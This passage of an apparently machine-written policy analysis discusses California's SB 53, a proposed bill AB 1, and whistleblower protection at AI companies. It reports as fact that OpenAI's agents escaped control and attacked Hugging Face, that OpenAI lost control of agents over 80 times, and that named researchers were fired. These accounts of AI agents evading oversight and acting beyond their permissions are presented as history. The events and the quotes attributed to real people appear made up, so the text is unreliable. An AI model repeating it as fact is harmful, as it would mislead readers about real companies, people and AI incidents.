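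The bill Newsom vetoed included both baseline standards and a shutdown capability. He has still said that the veto was "the right decision at the time", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). He can defend this up to a point, because he wrote in 2024 that rules should rest on evidence of what AI systems can do, and there was much more of that evidence in 2026. But the vetoed bill would have made developers produce some of it, and the evidence that changed the debate reached the public mostly because companies chose to publish it. Newsom's interests have also changed, as he is in his last weeks as governor and many people expect him to run for president.

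"It's not an 'I told you so' situation," Wiener said. "It's a 'Welcome to the team' situation." In July, shortly after the attack, he told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful", though he did not consider the work finished. By December his own view had also changed, and he wanted to lower the law's threshold for deciding which companies must write safety plans and report incidents.

### What AB 1 would change

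AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would turn many of the November recommendations into law. It would amend SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the text, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised AB 1 as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement".

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
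| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not listed as a catastrophic risk | Treated as a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Usually not reportable | Reportable in cases like those of summer 2026 |
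| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Assigned by the state and embedded in large developers |
| State power to stop a model | No specific power | Emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services |

The lower casualty threshold would not by itself have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because there was no known injury. To cover such cases, the bill separately extends the definition of a critical safety incident to losses of control like those of the summer. The lower threshold would matter more for the deception clause, because developers would find it harder to argue that a model's deception had not increased the risk of even one serious injury.

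AB 1 would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not just before releasing it. The final version of SB 1047 had a similar requirement.

An embedded evaluator would work inside a large developer and see problems as they arose. METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's limits on which dates and questions they could examine. A state-assigned evaluator would be in a stronger position to refuse such limits. The evaluator could also notice a warning sign that the company had decided was not worth reporting, which a shorter deadline or a wider definition cannot guarantee.

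According to Newsweek, the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. It could also order the developer to disclose information about an incident. Under SB 53, the state can stop a developer only by persuading a judge under some other law.

AB 1 also has a section on penalties. A developer that expected to earn $100 million from a month's use of a model would not suspend it to avoid a $1 million penalty, so enforcing an emergency order against the biggest companies would require the courts or penalties much larger than SB 53's.

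### Objections to AB 1

The most serious doubt is whether there are enough good evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, named conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology among the problems California is grappling with. METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. AB 1 would reduce that pressure by having the state assign evaluators. Some pressure would remain, because an evaluator may hope for a job at the company one day and few people outside the companies have the right skills.

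Calling the risk of a single serious injury catastrophic is also odd. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's short list of causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from control, the number of reports may stay manageable. But a developer could seldom rule out one injury from a model that can hack, so nearly every capable model might meet the definition of a "catastrophic" risk. The few serious warnings could then get lost among routine ones, as Andreessen Horowitz predicted would happen with SB 1047's certificates.

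The lower computing threshold would cover companies well behind the leaders and require them to report incidents too. But AB 1 reserves its strongest requirements for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Measuring spending instead of revenue makes sense because a start-up can train a dangerous model before it sells anything.

Emergency orders carry the risk of error and abuse. The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and would have to decide within hours whether a model was dangerous enough to stop. If it stopped a model by mistake, businesses that relied on the model would suffer. In June 2026, the federal government suspended access to two of Anthropic's models, which shows that officials will use such a power if they have it. Making each order lapse after a short time unless a court renewed it would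 remove much of this risk, and the state could still act in an emergency without waiting for a judge.

Mowshowitz expected some people to claim that the bill would protect the largest companies from competition. He argued that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers. He strongly endorsed AB 1 on the expectation that legislators would fix its technical problems. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, also welcomed it.

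AB 1 has better political prospects than SB 1047 had. Bonta is a sponsor, the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". But it was one of 21 AI bills introduced in the first days of the session, and legislators weakened both of its predecessors before passing them. A federal law could also override it.

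### The case for learning from disclosure first

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, makes the best case for SB 53's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait too long may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use what they have learned to write stricter rules.

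The events of 2026 give this argument some support. In the debate over SB 1047, both sides talked mostly about terrorists who might use a model to make a biological weapon. Detailed safety rules written then would probably have concentrated on such misuse, and might have included little about containing hundreds of agents during a hacking test. However, the vetoed bill's definition of a safety incident did cover models that act without instructions, so its drafters had considered more than misuse.

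The "verify" half of the approach fared worse in the first year. The state received no compulsory report of the year's best-known AI incident, and outside investigators saw only what OpenAI let them see. California's new register of AI auditors is not due until 2029, although Newsom has ordered agencies to speed it up. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence, but it can't do so if its definitions exclude what legislators most need to know.

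Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this. They call SB 53 a "critical first step", and want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and respond to the risk of recursive self-improvement. Their approach is therefore compatible with AB 1's wider reporting and perhaps with its embedded evaluators. Emergency orders would depart further from it, because an official would have to act on the evidence as well as collect it. Some of the contributors have a stake in the question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, co-led the working group that first proposed "trust but verify", and has since joined Anthropic.

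### How much one year can show

Legislators who want to hear about losses of control before somebody is injured now know that they cannot rely on SB 53 for this. The fault is in the law's definition, which uses the phrase "death or bodily injury", so one year is enough to find it and more years of data would not change it.

The first year's record is not enough to show whether SB 53 made developers more careful. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports AB 1, thought the law "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". Nobody can measure whether it made them somewhat safer. Models became much more capable during the year, so the number of incidents could have risen even if the law had worked well. The known incidents are also mostly those that companies chose to disclose, so a company that disclosed many may just be more honest than one that disclosed none.

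The first year of SB 53 also provides little evidence about whether state officials could judge a developer's precautions, because the law didn't require them to. Some useful rules would need little judgement. For example, a requirement to report whenever a model enters somebody else's systems without permission is almost as easy to apply as a maximum temperature for a restaurant's refrigerator. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to train is far harder, and in 2024 Anthropic mainly doubted the state's competence to make decisions of that kind. AB 1 would require officials both to apply a reporting rule like this one and to make those harder decisions.

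From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first report contains none, companies may have had no reportable incidents, they may have had some and not reported them, or the law's definition may have excluded most of what went wrong.

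## Do whistleblower protections bring safety problems out in time?

When a developer decides that an incident is not reportable, the state will usually learn of it only if an employee speaks up. SB 53 has applied to AI companies for less than a year, so the best evidence on whether legal protection makes people speak up comes from industries that have had such protection longer, mainly finance.

### Who finds corporate fraud

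*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first brought each one to light. Employees accounted for about 17% of the discoveries, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

Financial rewards made a large difference. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care, where federal law lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or lost responsibilities after speaking up.

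In 2010 Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud through the Dodd-Frank Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies already exposed to them through similar state laws. Fraud became roughly 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others.

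Both results concern laws that pay whistleblowers, whereas SB 53 only protects them against retaliation. Protection alone has a poorer record. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud. Only 3.6% of the employees won at the first stage, even though the law shifted the burden of proof to the employer in much the same way as SB 53 does. Many lost before anyone weighed the evidence, because officials decided that the law didn't cover their company or the misconduct they had reported, or that they had missed a deadline. SB 53's definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk could exclude claims in a similar way.

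Internal channels have a better record. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained more than a million reports made by employees of American listed companies through one provider's hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch associated a one-standard-deviation increase in reporting with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years. This is a correlation, and a company whose managers listen to staff may avoid lawsuits for other reasons too, but it suggests that having few hotline reports is not a good sign.

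### What carries over to AI

Fraud is already illegal, and it leaves invoices, emails and false accounts that an investigator can check. A breach of SB 53 can be similar. If a developer skips a test it promised in its framework, or publishes a false result, there will be records of it, and an official can understand them without a theory of AI risk. The evidence from finance is therefore a reasonable guide to reports of violations.

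It is a poor guide to reports of dangers that break no law. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at its booster manufacturer argued that cold weather might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. They had seen damaged seals after earlier flights but couldn't prove that the next ones would fail, and their managers approved the launch. SB 53 might well protect an AI engineer with similarly inconclusive evidence. But the Attorney General would still have to decide overnight whether to believe the engineer over the company, and would have no specific power to stop the AI model's launch.

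Aviation handles warnings in a way that doesn't depend on winning such an argument. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses, removed the names and shared the lessons across the industry. Regulators normally waive the penalty for an honest mistake that a pilot reports promptly. The reporting system works because near misses are common enough to compare, and they may now be common in AI too. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more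 than 80 times during testing.

Another difference from fraud is that a fraud nearly always has a human participant who knows about it, while an AI system can do something dangerous without anyone at the company noticing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and that the company claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A protected report could have warned the state only if somebody at OpenAI saw those signs and managers ignored them.

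The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower rewards would also be hard to copy. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation could never exceed the threshold above which the Commission pays. Even without that threshold, a 30% reward for one violation would be at most $300,000, less than many engineers at frontier developers earn in a year.

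### The executive OpenAI dismissed in January

Four episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show these problems in practice. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies.

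Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts why OpenAI dismissed her. SB 53's danger clause almost certainly would not have protected her objections, because a risk to children from sexual content is not one of the catastrophic risks the law lists. California's general whistleblower law would have protected her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break some other law and had told a superior.

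That legal question could decide a case like hers. Sayidali and colleagues write that "almost no one can prove" that the dismissal was retaliation. But if her objection counted as a protected report, the dismissal would probably fall within California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, which would help her. If she objected to a lawful product that she thought unwise, the presumption would not apply, and whistleblower law would not require OpenAI to prove its account of the dismissal.

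### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the three had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave few other details.

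The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and had reported it within minutes.

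Three advocates for AI whistleblowers saw a contradiction in the firings. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026), they noted that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord two days earlier, promising among other things to work with independent evaluators, and that the company had then "reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators". "Allegedly" is needed because the public doesn't know what the researchers shared. A company can welcome evaluators and still have legitimate rules about what its staff may tell them. OpenAI's case would be easier to assess if the company said which rule each researcher broke.

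SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations. As safety researchers, all three may well have been covered employees, but the law does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected disclosures, even when the developer has invited them in. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also told their managers that OpenAI was breaking its framework and that warning had contributed to the dismissals. Their public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies came after they had lost their jobs.

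The case also shows a general limit of whistleblower law. The three say they were doing ordinary safety work, not blowing the whistle on anyone. Such work involves talking to outsiders and can bring problems out earlier than a formal accusation would. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about them had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, the state-assigned evaluators that AB 1 would place inside large developers may have good access to computers but find employees reluctant to speak openly.

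### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

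The best-known reply from inside Anthropic came from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was giving a personal view, not the company's.

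David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he wanted laboratories run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

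Robinson's argument bears directly on enforcement before harm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that OpenAI looks for problems by trial and error and then improves its safeguards, a method that "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable.

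SB 53 would have done little for either man. Both went public, and the law doesn't protect public disclosures. Both had also chosen to leave, so neither was complaining of a dismissal. Coxon's warning was too general to count as a specific danger, and someone who trains models may not be a covered employee. Robinson was well placed to know whether OpenAI's published safety reports were accurate. If he had believed that one of them was materially false, he could have told the Attorney General under legal protection while he still worked there. But no clause of SB 53 covers criticism of a company's culture.

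Coxon's resignation nonetheless had a more visible political effect than any protected report is known to have had. It reportedly helped start Senate negotiations over a safety bill, though he disclosed no secrets. However, neither he nor Robinson warned the public in advance of a particular incident, and an official would need such a warning to prevent one.

### Has anyone used SB 53's protections?

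No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower sections appears to have become public by early December 2026. People may still have made reports that the public doesn't know about, because the Attorney General's first annual summary is not due until January 2027 and companies don't have to tell the state about reports made through their own channels.

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, so the law may also have required few such channels at first.

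The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI gives no clear sign of an informant. Its introduction quotes current and former employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but that warning is a forecast about the technology, not a report of a breach. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 losses of control during the state's investigation. However, a prosecutor might avoid mentioning a confidential source.

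In September, the New York attorney general's office publicly urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Such an appeal costs little and reaches people who would never read a statute.

No good survey shows whether employees of frontier developers know and trust their channels. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, drew on interviews with current and former insiders and concluded that many did not know, understand or trust their companies' systems. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. The post was written before SB 53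 took effect, when five of the six companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. It does not reliably measure how common these views were.

The same organisation, now called AIWI, has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six leading developers. The survey covers their concerns, the channels for raising them and the barriers to speaking up, and AIWI has promised to publish a report. Because the survey doesn't collect names, AIWI checks that respondents are genuine partly by asking about details that only insiders should know. People with complaints may be more likely to take part, but the survey would still be better evidence than a handful of interviews.

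*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The survey provides little evidence about catastrophic risk, because the question covered worries about accuracy and capability as well as safety. Someone who failed to challenge an exaggerated sales claim would count. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers.

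### Few problems, good channels or fear?

If the Attorney General's summary in January showed only a handful of reports, it would be hard to believe that there was little to report, after a year in which OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Research on finance is another reason for caution. In a later study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at large companies come to light.

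More plausibly, there were many problems but few that an employee could safely report. Most losses of control in testing injured nobody, so hiding them from the state was probably legal, and few would have threatened 50 casualties. Outsiders can also spot some violations themselves. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. An employee could have reported this to the state, but anyone could see online that the documents were missing.

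Companies might instead say that employees took their concerns to internal channels, which dealt with them. If so, Stubben and Welch's results suggest that those channels should receive many reports. Directors of large developers should know from their quarterly updates whether they do, but the public doesn't. The known details of the channels' design aren't very reassuring. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies named their legal and human resources departments among the recipients of reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

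Critics prefer to explain employees' silence by fear, and that explanation has some merit. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested against a colleague's dismissal, told an interviewer in 2023 that she had been terrified of never working in technology again. SB 53 can do little about that fear, because applicants would struggle to prove that other laboratories had rejected them for speaking out. The San Francisco Public Press also noted that the law doesn't address companies taking back equity from people who speak out, although a court might well treat this as retaliation if the report was protected.

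But many employees are willing to speak in public. In July, staff at some of the largest AI companies urged the federal government to slow the technology down, and WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) noted that vice presidents at Meta and Google had supported the letter. Signing a letter about the whole industry alongside one's bosses is much safer than accusing one's employer of skipping a test, so the letter doesn't prove that employees are unafraid. It does suggest that they fear making a specific accusation alone, which is the kind of disclosure the state most needs.

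Employees may also expect a report to achieve nothing. Researchers at the University of Manchester interviewed AI and software engineers in several industries and found that they could readily identify ethical risks but often lacked the authority, incentives and support to act on them (*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, 2026). The study was not about frontier developers or catastrophes, but an engineer at a frontier developer could reasonably doubt that the Attorney General would act on a danger that breaks no law, since he has no clear power to do so.

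Reports have had large effects where officials had the power to act on them. In a collection of insiders' stories, AIWI describes an insider whose safety reports to American regulators contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles. Those regulators had the power to demand a recall. However, AIWI chose its cases, and warnings that officials ignored are less likely to become well known.

Legal protection can reduce employees' fear of retaliation but does little to change a belief that reporting is futile, so the two reasons for silence need different remedies. The Attorney General's summary will not distinguish between them. It would help if developers also had to publish how many reports their internal channels received and how many led to a change. A company with many internal reports and few external ones could then fairly claim that its channel worked, while a company with almost none of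 either would need to explain why.
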